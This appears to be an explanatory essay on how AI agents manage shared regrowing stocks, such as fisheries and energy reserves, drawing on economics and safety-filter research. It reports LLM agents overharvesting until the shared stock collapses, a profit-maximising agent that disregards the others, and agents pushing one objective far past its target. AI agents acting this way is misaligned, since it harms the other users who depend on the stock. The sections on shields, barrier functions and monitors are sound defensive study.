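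Better models can also restrain worse ones, within limits. Curvo and colleagues put one GPT-4o-mini agent, which overfishes when it plays with its own copies, among four DeepSeek-V3 agents. In one conversation, after catching 20 tonnes in the first month, it agreed to 10 when a DeepSeek agent explained the danger. All the runs with this mix survived, but when one GPT-4o-mini agent joined four GPT-4-turbo agents, the fish stock collapsed after about four months on average. With two GPT-4o-mini agents and three DeepSeek-V3 agents, one run survived and two collapsed, after three and four months. When GPT-4o-mini was in the majority, the stock lasted little more than a month. Persuasion starts only after the first harvest, when there may already be too few fish left to save.

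Groups cope less well with an agent that has a selfish goal. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents settle into a routine for three months, then added a fifth that was told to maximise its own profit and disregard the others. The stock survived in 33 per cent of runs, down from 53 per cent, and the average harvest per agent fell by nearly half. In one of the successful runs, the newcomer harvested heavily at first, then cut back after the others argued with it.

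### A shared energy reserve

In the July 2026 study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, four copies of one model share the energy reserve described earlier, whose charge regrows by the logistic rule. The agents can't talk to each other. Each manages one electricity user that also generates power, such as a household with solar panels. The user has 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) to spare by day and needs 10 kWh at night, but the agent can switch off up to 3 kWh of that demand. If every agent stores its whole surplus in its own battery and switches nothing off, each is 2.75 kWh short, and together they need 11 kWh a night from the reserve.

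The reserve holds 60 kWh and starts half full. The agents' need is 11 kWh in every condition, and only the growth rate varies, so that the need is 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2 times the peak regrowth. At 0.8, the reserve can easily supply everyone. At 1.2, regrowth never exceeds 9.17 kWh a day, so agents that request their full need will run the reserve down.

The researchers instructed each agent to keep its own electricity supply going for as long as the run lasted. They told the agents that the reserve was finite and shared, and that drawing it down heavily would reduce its future capacity for everyone. They did not ask the agents to preserve it or to cooperate. Each run lasted 24 rounds, a number the agents did not know. The three models, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3, each played ten runs in each of six conditions, for a total of 180. Four conditions were the levels of need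 above, with the models set to low reasoning effort. The other two repeated the 1.2 level, one with more reasoning effort and the other with a faster-growing reserve.

The main measurement is the reserve gap. At the end of each round, the researchers compared the reserve with half of its current capacity, the level at which it regrows fastest. They recorded any shortfall as a fraction of that level, or zero if there was none. The reserve gap is the average of these values over all 24 rounds. A reserve that stays at least half full for twelve rounds and is empty for the other twelve has a gap of 0.5. The fleet in the running example that catches 120 tonnes a year would have a gap of 0.66 over 24 years.

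| Model | Need 0.8 × peak | 1.0 × | 1.1 × | 1.2 × | 1.2 ×, more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

All three models kept the reserve healthy when their need did not exceed peak regrowth and ran it down when their need was higher. The change is sharp, since for each model all ten runs at 1.1 had a larger gap than any run at 1.0. The runs at 0.8 and 1.0 also show that the instructions did not simply make the agents drain any reserve they were given.

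At 1.2 and low effort, the agents emptied the reserve in 29 of the 30 runs. The researchers count the reserve as empty when a round ends with 0.5 kWh or less. This first happened in round 14 on average for Grok, 17 for Gemini and 20 for GPT. After that, only the agents' own contributions could refill the reserve, and the agents never restored it. They then had to buy expensive power from the grid. Each model bought more than 93 per cent of its grid power in the second half of the run, so an evaluation that stopped after twelve rounds would have missed most of the harm.

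In the first twelve rounds, the GPT agents requested on average only 4 per cent more than peak regrowth, but all ten of their runs still ended with an empty reserve. Like the fishery at 500 tonnes, a half-full reserve has no margin for even a small excess. Faster growth did not save the reserve either. When the researchers raised both the growth rate and the agents' need so that the ratio stayed at 1.2, the gaps grew to between 0.63 and 0.72.

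### Could the agents have avoided it?

The agents had to hold back very little. At the 1.2 level, they together needed about 2 kWh a night more than the reserve could sustainably supply, allowing for normal wear on its capacity. If each had switched off about 0.5 of the 3 kWh it could do without, their requests would have roughly matched peak regrowth.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used a computed planner to check whether the agents could have preserved the reserve. The planner chooses one fixed rule for how much all four agents contribute, switch off and request, and it counts a kilowatt-hour bought from the grid as twice as bad as one switched off. With a discount factor of 0.95 per round, the planner's reserve gap was zero at every level of need, so the agents had actions available that would have preserved the reserve.

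The researchers also computed what would happen if each user chose the best rule for itself and ignored the effect on the others. With a discount factor of 0.95, the reserve survived here too. With 0.90, the gap was 0.36 at the 1.1 level and 0.58 at the 1.2 level, almost the same as Grok's. In these calculations, self-interest emptied the reserve only when later rounds were also discounted more heavily.

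Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues describe the agents as behaving like impatient optimisers only in the sense that the reserve followed a similar path. The match does not mean that Grok has a discount factor of 0.90, and they do not claim that it does. Limited planning, a poor understanding of how the reserve refills, or a failure to coordinate could each have produced that path, and their experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

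The agents seem quite likely to have misunderstood, given how the researchers worded the instructions. They told the agents that the reserve received "more inflow when the reserve has room, none when it is full". This is true while the reserve is more than half full. Below that level, inflow falls as the reserve empties, which the instructions did not mention. The agents could see the inflow expected in the current round, but they had no record of earlier rounds that might have shown it shrinking. The planner's rule, by contrast, was calculated from the true regrowth curve. The comparison shows that conservation was possible, but the agents may not have had enough information to see how.

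More reasoning helped only one of the three models, Gemini. Its gap at the 1.2 level fell from 0.46 to 0.10, though its average reserve still dropped below half capacity at some point. The gaps for GPT and Grok rose slightly, but the increases could easily be due to chance. If the agents had only needed more time to work out the consequences, all three models would probably have improved. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also cite experiments with other cooperation games in which stronger reasoning did not reliably make models more cooperative.

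They call the result a coordination failure, which describes the outcome well, since four agents together lost something they all needed. But they did not test one agent controlling the whole reserve. If that agent had also emptied it, the problem would lie in how the model handles a regrowing stock, and better communication between agents would not be enough to solve it.

### One agent with nobody to compete against

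*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2026) tested agents acting alone. The work was first released in 2025, and the February 2026 version covers two older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Each model played ten trials of 100 steps in each of four tasks. At every step, it saw the full history of its actions and the resulting rewards, with a separate score for each objective.

One of the tasks was to harvest a renewable resource. If the agent takes h units from a stock of P, the stock at the next step is

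(P − h + 1)^1.1, up to a maximum of 20

From a full stock of 20, an agent can take 5 units at every step forever. It can also recover from overharvesting, because even an empty stock grows back by one unit. Neither Claude 3.5 Haiku nor GPT-4o mini settled on a good steady harvest. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too much, which slowed the regrowth. GPT-4o mini tended to let the stock fill up and then take too little. In one trial, it ended by repeating harvests of 2, 3 and 4 from a full stock, averaging 3 units per step when it could have taken 5.

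Both models mostly kept a single quantity near a target. The quantity drifted at random, and the agent could add to it but not reduce it, earning one point for each unit added. If the quantity strayed more than 10 units from the target, the agent lost 10 points for every unit of the difference, so it had a strong reason to stop adding in time.

When there were two such quantities, both models sometimes pushed one of them far past its target, even though the quantities were independent. In one trial, GPT-4o mini held both near their targets of 100 for 41 steps, then began adding to one that was already high enough and finished 227 units over. In another, it began to overshoot at step 8, made larger and larger additions from step 31, and finished almost 11,000 units over. In a third, a long run of needless additions started at step 67.

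Something similar happened when the agents had 10 units per step to divide between two totals. Each total brought diminishing returns, and the agent lost points if the two became unequal. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all 10 units into the same total at every step from step 11 to the end. In another trial, GPT-4o mini did so from step 6, although its instructions included an explicit hint to balance the two.

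Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose these trials to illustrate types of failure, and they do not report how often each type occurred. Some trials went well for all 100 steps. The evidence shows that such failures happen, often after a period of good behaviour, but it doesn't give a failure rate to compare with the figures from GovSim or the energy reserve.

One hypothesis in *BioBlue* is that the models started to continue the pattern of their own recent actions instead of following the instructions. The paper does not claim to have shown this, and another version of its abstract says it is an open question why the runaway behaviour appeared only with several objectives. An agent that must produce something and also protect a stock always has at least two quantities to watch, so success with one quantity is weak evidence that it would manage both.

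The two kinds of experiment appear to reveal different weaknesses. The BioBlue agents had no competitors, so poor coordination can't explain their mistakes. The agents in the energy study saw no record of their earlier actions, so they can't have been repeating those actions. A system with several agents and a long memory could have both problems.

### From simulations to deployed systems

The GovSim and BioBlue results come from models that are now old, and two of the three models in the energy study are small, inexpensive versions. None of the experiments tested the strongest models of 2026. The survival rates they report are weak evidence of what those models would do, especially since GovSim scores differed widely between the weaker and stronger models of 2024.

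The wording of a task can matter as much as the model. Curvo and colleagues rewrote the fishery as a mathematically equivalent problem in which rubbish piles up in a shared house and each resident must give up some personal benefit to carry some of it out. Eight of the eleven models they tried lasted twelve months in every run, compared with three of the eleven in the fishery. Curvo and colleagues suggest that the models respond more strongly to a threatened loss than to a possible gain. A result obtained with one description of a stock may not hold for another, and the energy study used only one set of instructions.

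The collapse of the reserve also depends on a rule borrowed from fisheries. A real battery charges from outside, however empty it is, as Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge. They describe the reserve as an abstraction, not a model of a physical storage system. Their result applies more naturally to stocks such as fish, since a real battery would recover its charge after heavy use, though not necessarily its lost capacity.

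Operators could also let deployed agents talk, limit their total use, or give them a tool that simulates the stock before they act. The energy study tested none of these. It does suggest a problem for short-horizon training such as MONA. As Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues point out, a group of short-sighted agents can still do long-term damage to a stock they share, without any of them planning it.

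The simulations were easier than most real tasks in one respect. The energy agents could read the exact level of the reserve in every round, and the GovSim agents knew how many fish were in the lake. A recommendation service cannot measure its users' trust as precisely.

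## What must be maintained for use to count as sustainable?

Designers have to decide what a safeguard should keep intact before they choose between a constraint, a budget, a penalty and a monitor. In the fishery, they could require the stock of fish to stay above a certain level. Or they could require only that the owner's total wealth does not fall. The owner could then fish faster than the stock regrows, put the money into something else, such as farmland, and still meet the requirement even if the fish run out.

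What economists call weak sustainability requires maintaining total wealth. Strong sustainability sets a separate floor for each critical stock, and gains elsewhere do not make up for falling below it. The two conditions differ on how far one stock can replace another, and designers take a position on that when they write a reward, whether they mean to or not.

### Keeping the total intact

Arrow, Dasgupta and colleagues (2004), in *Are We Consuming Too Much?*, define weak sustainability in terms of V, the total welfare that people will enjoy from now on, with later welfare discounted. Use is sustainable at a given moment if V is not falling. V depends on all of a society's stocks, including machines, skills and natural resources. The accounting price of a stock is the amount that one more unit of it adds to V, so for small changes

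change in V = price₁ × change in stock₁ + price₂ × change in stock₂ + …

The value of all the stocks at these prices is inclusive wealth, which Arrow and colleagues call genuine wealth. If inclusive wealth is what must be maintained, one stock may shrink as long as others grow enough to make up the lost value. The fleet that catches 120 tonnes a year could therefore reduce its stock by 20 tonnes in the first year if the owner added something else worth as much.

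Arrow and colleagues estimated these changes for several countries and regions over roughly the last three decades of the twentieth century. In the Middle East and North Africa, net investment in buildings and machines was 14.7 per cent of national income a year, and spending on education was 4.7 per cent. But the region used up energy reserves worth 25.5 per cent, and the overall balance was −7.1 per cent. Income did not reflect this loss, just as the catch did not in the fishery. Income per person grew by 0.7 per cent a year while estimated wealth per person fell by 3.8 per cent.

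### Hartwick's rule and Solow's condition

A society that mines a mineral deposit can keep its total wealth intact only by building up other stocks. In 1977 the economist John Hartwick proposed that it should invest everything it earns from the resource, after extraction costs, in machines and other capital that people can produce. In *The Hartwick Rule*, Asheim and Buchholz (2000) state the general form of this rule, in which the total value of net investment, counting depletion as negative, must be zero at all times. They prove that consumption then stays constant if population and technology do not change and markets price every stock efficiently. On such a path, any rise in consumption would have to come out of the value of net investment, which is fixed at zero.

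Robert Solow had shown in 1974 when constant consumption is possible at all. Suppose that output depends on machines and ore in this way:

output = constant × machines^0.75 × ore^0.25

An economy starts with machines worth 500 and uses them with ore to produce 100 a year. It invests the ore's share of output, a quarter or 25, in more machines, and people consume the other 75. After 20 years the machines are worth 1,000, so the economy needs only an eighth as much ore for the same output. The need for ore falls so fast that a deposit that would last ten years at the initial rate of extraction never runs out.

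This works because the exponent on machines is larger than the exponent on ore, which is Solow's condition. If both were 0.5, doubling the machines would only halve the need for ore, and any finite deposit would eventually run out. Hamilton (1995) notes that Solow's result also requires a Cobb-Douglas production function. In such a function, enough machines can make up for almost any shortage of ore.

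Following Hartwick's rule for a time does not show that consumption is sustainable. Suppose the deposit held only eight years' supply. The economy could still invest 25, consume 75 and balance its accounts every year, but the ore would be gone in about 25 years because people would have been consuming more than the smaller deposit could support indefinitely. Asheim and Buchholz make the general point that an economy can obey the rule in the short run while consuming above the highest sustainable level.

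Maximising welfare doesn't guarantee sustainability either. Arrow and colleagues cite a result by Dasgupta and Heal for an economy like Solow's. With any positive discount rate, the plan that maximises discounted welfare lets consumption fall towards zero in the long run, even where constant consumption is possible. So even an agent with a complete objective would need weak sustainability as a separate condition if its designers wanted later generations to do as well as earlier ones.

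### A floor for each stock

In *Toward Some Operational Principles of Sustainable Development*, Daly (1990) argues that machines can replace very little of what nature supplies. A builder with three times as many saws can't build the same house with half the lumber, and larger nets don't make up for missing fish. If tools and materials are complements, whichever is scarcer limits output. Daly thinks natural resources increasingly set that limit, and that each kind of resource needs its own rule.

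For a renewable stock, the harvest should equal regrowth. This rule doesn't determine how large the stock should be, since the running example's fishery can supply 75 tonnes a year from a stock of either 250 or 750 tonnes. Daly would keep the stock at the size that gives the highest sustainable yearly profit, without discounting. That size is 500 tonnes if fishing is free. With the harvest costs from the second section, it is about 542 tonnes, compared with 489 for an agent with a discount factor of 0.95.

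Waste should not exceed what the surroundings can absorb. Daly treats this capacity as a stock too, and it may run short before the resource does. For coal, he considers the capacity to absorb emissions a tighter limit than the amount left in the ground.

Any use of a non-renewable stock shrinks it, so Daly limits its depletion to the rate at which people create renewable substitutes. He adopts a method from the economist Salah El Serafy, which splits the receipts into income to spend and capital to invest. Suppose a mine earns 100 a year for 20 years and the substitute grows by 5 per cent a year. If the owner invests 37.7 a year and spends 62.3, the investment will yield 62.3 a year for ever once the mine is empty. At 2 per cent growth, the owner could spend only 32.7 a year.

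Daly leaves open whether the substitute must serve the same purpose, as when an oil company plants trees to make wood alcohol, or whether any renewable project of equal value will do. He suggests trying the looser requirement first, which brings this part of his scheme close to Hartwick's rule.

The safe minimum standard, an older idea from the economist Siegfried Ciriacy-Wantrup, sets floors only where a loss might be permanent. He observed that some renewable stocks have a critical zone, a range so low that any further reduction risks losing them for good, and the standard is to stay out of it. The simulated lake in GovSim has a critical zone because its fish never recover once fewer than 5 tonnes are left. In the logistic fishery, even a single tonne would grow back, so there is no such zone.

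Bishop and Scott, in *The Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation and Environmental Economics*, base the standard on three premises: an irreversible loss may turn out to be very large, nobody knows whether it will, and it is unfair to impose that uncertainty on later generations. They do not want the standard enforced regardless of cost. Bishop's 1978 version is to maintain it unless the costs are unacceptably large, which makes it weaker than a hard constraint.

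### What a weighted reward assumes

In the fishery, money can make up for some losses but not others. Suppose fish sell for 1 unit a tonne, fishing is free, and the owner can put money into a fund that pays 5 per cent a year. The owner starts with 500 tonnes of fish, catches some of this breeding stock, invests the proceeds, and from then on catches only the regrowth.

| Fish stock (tonnes) | Catch per year | Fund income per year | Total income |
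|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 450 | 99 | 2.5 | 101.5 |
| 400 | 96 | 5 | 101 |

An owner who wants only income is better off with 400 tonnes of fish than with 500. The annual catch is 4 tonnes smaller, but the fund brings in 5 units a year, so the gain in the fund compensates for the loss of fish.

Suppose the fish feed a village that needs 99 tonnes a year and can't get food from anywhere else. With a stock of 400 tonnes, the village is 3 tonnes short every year, and the fund can't make up the shortfall, however much money it holds.

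A reward that adds the catch and the fund income, each with a fixed weight, treats the two cases alike. With equal weights, the agent keeps the stock at about 438 tonnes, where total income is highest and the village is about half a tonne short each year. If the designers give each tonne of catch ten times the weight, the agent keeps 494 tonnes and the village has enough. But if another fund offers 60 per cent, the agent takes the stock down to 425 tonnes. Whatever the weights, some gain in money is large enough to outweigh the shortage.

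A floor of 450 tonnes protects the village's food whatever the fund pays. If the fund pays 5 per cent, the floor costs the owner only about 0.06 units of income a year. Designers who prefer a single reward can include a penalty for depletion in it, and a penalty that rises steeply enough near 450 tonnes would work much like the floor.

### Unreliable prices and conflicting floors

Critics of weak sustainability doubt that anyone can find the right prices. Arrow and colleagues, who rely on such prices, concede that the evidence for them "is very weak". Their estimates used market prices, which are often too low for natural resources, and left out fisheries, soil, water and biodiversity for lack of data. The results also depended on an assumed ratio of national income to wealth. When Arrow and colleagues lowered this ratio to 0.10, estimated growth in wealth per person turned negative in Bangladesh,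 India, Nepal and the United States.

Thresholds make pricing even harder. Arrow and colleagues describe shallow lakes that absorb phosphorus from sewage and farmland with little harm until the plants on the bottom die. The sediment then releases its own phosphorus, and the water can turn from clear to cloudy within a month. A price based on past harm would be far too low just before the change.

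Defenders of weak sustainability can reply that a correct accounting price would already include that risk. If nothing can replace a stock, its price should become very high as it runs short. Asheim and Buchholz show that Hartwick's rule applies even in models where machines can't replace the natural resource at all, so weak sustainability doesn't depend on easy substitution. But somebody must know the prices and revise them as the stocks change, because an accounting price is valid only for small changes. This is a serious problem for an agent that optimises hard against a price its designers set once.

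Mainstream economists also question whether the losses that floors prevent are large. Bishop and Scott report an estimate by Simpson and Craft that one more species is worth about $33,000 to pharmaceutical research, under assumptions that favor conservation. Bishop and Scott reply that decision-makers don't know all the possible outcomes, let alone their probabilities, so they can't calculate a reliable expected value. This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't determine where to put the floor or how many stocks should have one.

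Too many floors can leave no permitted action. Suppose the fishing agent's designers require at least 800 tonnes of fish in the water for the seabirds described in the second section, and 99 tonnes of food a year for the village. At 800 tonnes, the stock regrows by only 64 tonnes a year, so no lasting plan can meet both floors. An agent with a weighted reward would still choose an action. Designers can compute in advance whether a set of floors can be met for ever, but if it can't, someone still has to decide which floor to relax. Maintaining the total can also be impossible. Arrow and colleagues acknowledge that an economy that depends heavily enough on exhaustible resources may have no sustainable path.

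In *Resource Scarcity and Sustainability*, Randall (2021) describes a compromise that allows substitution by default and sets floors only for a few stocks that are both essential and under threat. Resources' *The Difficulty in Defining Sustainability* likewise treats the safe minimum standard as a line that society draws between moral duties and ordinary trade-offs. This compromise is probably the most workable choice for most AI systems, because designers need prices only for stocks where a pricing error would be tolerable. They still have to identify the critical stocks beforehand.

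### Caps and satisficing in AI

Some economists want AI developers to adopt floors and ceilings much more widely. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) that systems developed in an economy devoted to growth are likely to pursue growth at the expense of people and the environment. They draw on post-growth economics, which puts well-being and ecological limits ahead of rising national income. They propose replacing optimisation with satisficing, which they define as "meeting multiple non-substitutable thresholds simultaneously", without taking any single objective to an extreme. Their guide is the Doughnut, economist Kate Raworth's diagram of floors for social needs such as health and education, and ceilings for environmental pressures such as climate change.

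They also propose limits on the resources that AI itself consumes, including "compute budgets" and caps on the energy use of data centres. Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) had argued for caps in *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI*. Between 2010 and 2018, computing in data centres grew by 550 per cent while their electricity use rose by only about 6 per cent, because efficiency improved and demand levelled off. Wiesner and colleagues don't expect demand to level off for models that reason step by step, since more computing keeps improving the models' answers and developers can reinvest any savings immediately. Both papers accept taxes as an alternative to caps. A tax allows the substitution that a cap rules out, because a sufficiently valuable use can continue.

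A cap on the rate of use protects a stock only if whoever sets it knows how fast the stock regrows and lowers the cap when the stock is low. Both papers also claim that a cap guarantees sustainability, because use can't exceed it. But with a cap of 120 tonnes a year, the fleet in the first section would still have emptied the sea in fourteen years.

Satisficing has a similar weakness if the thresholds apply only to output. The agent in the second section whose target was only 80 tonnes of fish a year could still destroy a stock of 250 tonnes. Adding a threshold of 500 tonnes for the stock would rule that out, and any steady stock between 500 and 724 tonnes would meet both conditions. O'Neill and colleagues say that satisficing means more than finding a state that meets the minimums, but their definition does not specify how a system should choose among the many states that do.

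The Doughnut also gives little guidance to a system that starts outside its thresholds. With 250 tonnes of fish, regrowth is 75 tonnes, so the agent can't catch 80 tonnes and rebuild the stock at the same time. The world is in a similar position. O'Neill and colleagues report that humanity has crossed seven of nine planetary boundaries, while billions of people can't meet their essential needs. An AI system told to bring the world inside the Doughnut would need some way of weighing one stock against another to decide which shortfalls to repair first and how much worse the others could become in the meantime.

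## How does a hard constraint on the state protect a stock?

One way to enforce a hard constraint on a stock is to forecast the result of each action and block those that would take the stock below its floor. This fails when the agent must also meet another condition, because the stock can be above its floor but already too low to stay there while the agent meets that condition.

Suppose the fishery's designers require a stock of at least 200 tonnes and a catch of at least 90 tonnes a year. The agent starts with 500 tonnes of fish and tries to catch 120 a year. A program that checks only next year's stock allows this for ten years. In year eleven it cuts the catch to 114 tonnes, which leaves exactly 200. The stock then grows by 64 tonnes, so in year twelve the agent can take at most 64 without reducing the stock below 200. Because it must also take at least 90, it has no permitted action.

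The agent made the decisive mistake in year eight, when its catch reduced the stock from 344 tonnes to 314. At a stock of 342 tonnes, regrowth equals the minimum catch of 90 tonnes. Below that level, the stock shrinks even if the agent takes only the minimum, and a smaller stock regrows by less. Any stock between 200 and 342 tonnes therefore meets the 200-tonne floor today, but the agent can't meet both the floor and the minimum catch forever.

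### The viability kernel

The viability kernel is the set of states from which at least one course of action meets the constraints for ever. The concept comes from the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin. *Viable harvest of monotone bioeconomic models* (De Lara, Gajardo and Ramírez, 2009) applies it to fisheries that need both a minimum stock and a minimum catch. In the example, the kernel contains every stock from 342 tonnes upwards. Regrowth drops below 90 tonnes again when the stock is above 658 tonnes, but a fleet that takes 90 tonnes only brings the stock down towards 658, where it stays.

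Designers can compute the kernel by working backwards. They start with the states that meet the constraints now and remove any state from which every permitted action leads outside the set. They repeat this step with the smaller set. After k rounds, the set contains the states from which the agent can meet the constraints for k more years. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) proves under fairly general conditions that these sets shrink to the kernel, and that the kernel is the largest set of acceptable states in which an agent can remain.

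| Years for which both conditions can hold | Lowest stock (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 200 |
| 1 | 221 |
| 2 | 238 |
| 5 | 275 |
| 10 | 308 |
| 20 | 332 |
| For ever | 342 |

The first round removes stocks below 221 tonnes. At 221, regrowth is 69 tonnes, so a catch of 90 leaves exactly 200. The second round removes stocks that can't stay at or above 221 for a year, and so on.

A program that blocks any catch that would leave less than 342 tonnes of stock lets the agent take 120 tonnes a year for seven years. It then cuts the catch to 92 tonnes in the eighth year and 90 tonnes a year after that, and from then on both conditions hold indefinitely.

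Eisenack, Scheffran and Kropp's *Viability Analysis of Management Frameworks for Fisheries* gives a quick test for whether a floor and a minimum catch are compatible at every stock above the floor. Regrowth at the floor must be at least as large as the minimum catch. Here regrowth at the floor is only 64 tonnes, so the designers have to lower the minimum catch to 64 tonnes or raise the floor to 342 tonnes.

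A stock outside the kernel may still recover if the designers can suspend the minimum catch. One year without fishing brings a stock of 300 tonnes to 384, which is back inside the kernel. *Dynamic Decision Modeling for Viable Short and Long Term Production Policies* (2025) uses the term capture basin for the states from which a system can still reach the kernel while meeting whatever constraints apply on the way.

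### Slowing down before the floor

An agent at the edge of the kernel has no room for error. At 342 tonnes it must take exactly 90, and if the stock slips slightly, it keeps falling. Designers can instead make the agent slow down as it approaches a limit, using a control barrier function. This is a measure of the safety margin that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, such as the stock minus the floor. In discrete time, a common rule is

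next margin ≥ (1 − s) × current margin

where s is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. As *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) explains, s = 1 only stops the agent from crossing the edge, while values near 0 make the rule intervene early.

With a floor of 400 tonnes and s = 0.2, the margin may shrink by at most 20 per cent a year, so the largest permitted catch is the year's regrowth plus 20 per cent of the margin.

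| Stock (tonnes) | Regrowth | Largest catch, s = 1 | Largest catch, s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 | 200 | 120 |
| 450 | 99 | 149 | 109 |
| 420 | 97 | 117 | 101 |
| 400 | 96 | 96 | 96 |

An agent that always takes the maximum under s = 0.2 catches 120 tonnes in the first year and 116 in the second. Its catch then declines gradually towards 96. With s = 1, it catches 200 tonnes in the first year and 96 a year after that.

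A margin counts as a barrier function only if, at every point in the safe set, the agent has some action that satisfies the rule. The floor of 400 passes this test even with a minimum catch of 90, because the agent may still take 96 tonnes when the stock is at the floor, but the floor of 200 fails. Designers therefore need to find a set the agent can stay in before they can build a valid barrier function. *Safety with Agency* (2025) notes that the set a barrier function protects is generally smaller than the largest safe set. Here, a floor of 400 excludes stocks between 342 and 400 tonnes, which are also viable.

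The length of a time step also matters. If an agent could adjust its catch continuously, the margin could shrink at any rate proportional to its size and never reach zero. But a rate of 1.5 per year, applied once a year, permits a catch of 250 tonnes from a stock of 500 and leaves 350, well below the floor. According to *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2024), running a continuous-time rule in discrete steps can cause such violations or make the controls switch rapidly back and forth.

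### Filters that correct an agent's actions

An action filter, or shield, can work with any kind of agent. It checks each action the agent proposes and replaces it if it is unsafe. A filter based on a barrier function substitutes the closest permitted action, so if the agent proposes taking 120 tonnes from a stock of 420, the filter reduces this to 101. *Using Finite-Time Control to Synthesize Dynamic Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) states that such a filter can always find a permitted action if its barrier function is valid and sufficiently regular.

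Other filters leave the agent alone until the last safe moment, then switch to a fallback policy. To find that moment, designers can use reachability analysis, which calculates the smallest margin the system will ever have if the agent does its best to keep the margin large:

safety value = maximum over policies of (minimum over time of the margin)

If the value is negative, the state is outside the kernel. With the floor of 200 tonnes and the minimum catch of 90, a stock of 500 tonnes has a safety value of 300, because the best policy keeps the stock at or above 500. At 341 tonnes the value is −200, because the stock will eventually run out.

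*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language-model agents. One example is a shopping assistant that must keep its user's bank balance, a stock with a floor, above the monthly cost of living. The researchers trained a small language model, ReGuard, to estimate the safety value from text and choose recovery actions.

In a driving simulation, ReGuard steered a car safely to its goal in 77.3 per cent of runs, compared with 39.5 per cent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 85.2 per cent for a controller with direct access to the simulator's state. In a shopping test, the agent had to bring a cart below $50 by removing at most five items. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, while the small model without the safety training succeeded with five. Eight carts are too few to show much about how reliable ReGuard is.

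Pandya and colleagues also tested a monitor that predicted only whether the next action would cause a crash. Pairing it with a recovery policy barely raised the success rate, even though that policy drove nearly as well as the best controller when it controlled the car throughout. The monitor raised the alarm too late for recovery, as the one-year check did in the fishery. ReGuard intervened earlier, but it overestimated its ability to recover. It flagged only 56 per cent of the actions from which its fallback policy then failed to keep the car safe.

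A check that looks a fixed number of steps ahead can detect only violations that occur within those steps. Mguni, Yang and colleagues, in *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints*, use a shield that samples short simulated futures and rejects an action if those futures enter a forbidden region. In a diabetes simulator, their agent kept blood glucose in the target range 90.9 per cent of the time and never let it fall below that range. Every method they compared had the same shield, so the shield does not explain why their agent did better than the others. In the fishery, a shield that looked five years ahead would allow stocks as low as 275 tonnes.

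Discounting can hide a distant breach too. Pandya and colleagues train their filter on a discounted version of the safety value because standard learning methods require one. With a yearly discount factor of 0.85, their formula gives a positive score to catching 90 tonnes from a stock of 300, even though the stock will inevitably fall below 200 nine years later. The score is negative with a factor of 0.9.

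A filter also needs control over what happens. When ReGuard could only advise a simulated human driver, it raised the success rate from 44.9 to only 64.2 per cent, even though the researchers had told it the correct manoeuvre. Eisenack and colleagues found a similar weakness in fisheries where scientists recommend a total catch and fishing firms negotiate the quotas. If the scientists recommend a catch equal to the regrowth and the firms want to catch more, the negotiated catch exceeds the recommendation and the stock shrinks.

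### When the growth rate is wrong

The kernel and the barrier rule both depend on a forecast of regrowth. Suppose the designers believe the growth rate is 0.4 but it is really 0.3. Peak regrowth is then 75 tonnes, so no stock can sustain the minimum catch of 90 and the true kernel is empty. Their filter would still treat every stock above 342 tonnes as safe. If the stock starts at 500 and the agent takes only the minimum each year, the stock falls below 342 by the start of year eleven and below the floor of 200 by the start of year sixteen.

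With accurate stock counts, the designers would discover the mistake much sooner. After one year, they would expect 510 tonnes and find 485. If the counts are unreliable, they may dismiss the gap as measurement error, a problem discussed in a later section.

Barrier rules can fail less severely. Suppose there is no minimum catch, the floor is 400 tonnes, and the agent always takes the largest catch allowed by the rule with s = 0.2. If the stock falls below the floor, the rule requires the shortfall to shrink by at least 20 per cent a year. The table shows where the stock settles.

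| Growth rate the filter assumes | True growth rate | Final stock (tonnes) | Yearly catch (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 400 | 96 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 296 | 62 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 400 | 72 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 525 | 100 |

If the growth rate is overestimated, the stock falls about 100 tonnes below the floor but not to zero. Underestimating the rate reduces the first year's catch from 120 tonnes to 95, but the eventual catch is higher than with the correct rate because the floor is below 500 tonnes, the stock size at which regrowth peaks. With a floor above 500 tonnes, the same underestimate would lower the long-run catch.

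Robust barrier rules build in this caution by adjusting the condition so that the system stays in the safe set under any disturbance or model error up to a stated bound, as *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. The same can be done for a kernel, but the kernel may shrink considerably. Suppose the growth rate is 0.4 after all, the minimum catch is 90 tonnes, and bad weather can kill extra fish in any year. If the loss is at most 5 tonnes, the kernel starts at 388 tonnes instead of 342. If the loss can reach 10 tonnes, the kernel starts at 500, and if it can be any larger, the kernel is empty.

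No filter can guarantee that a stock stays above its floor if the random shocks to it are unbounded. The shocks in Rawat's simulated fishery follow a normal distribution, so losses of any size are possible, though very large ones are very unlikely. Given unlimited time, one of these losses will eventually take the stock below any positive floor, so designers can only limit the probability of this happening within a given period.

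### When the constraints conflict

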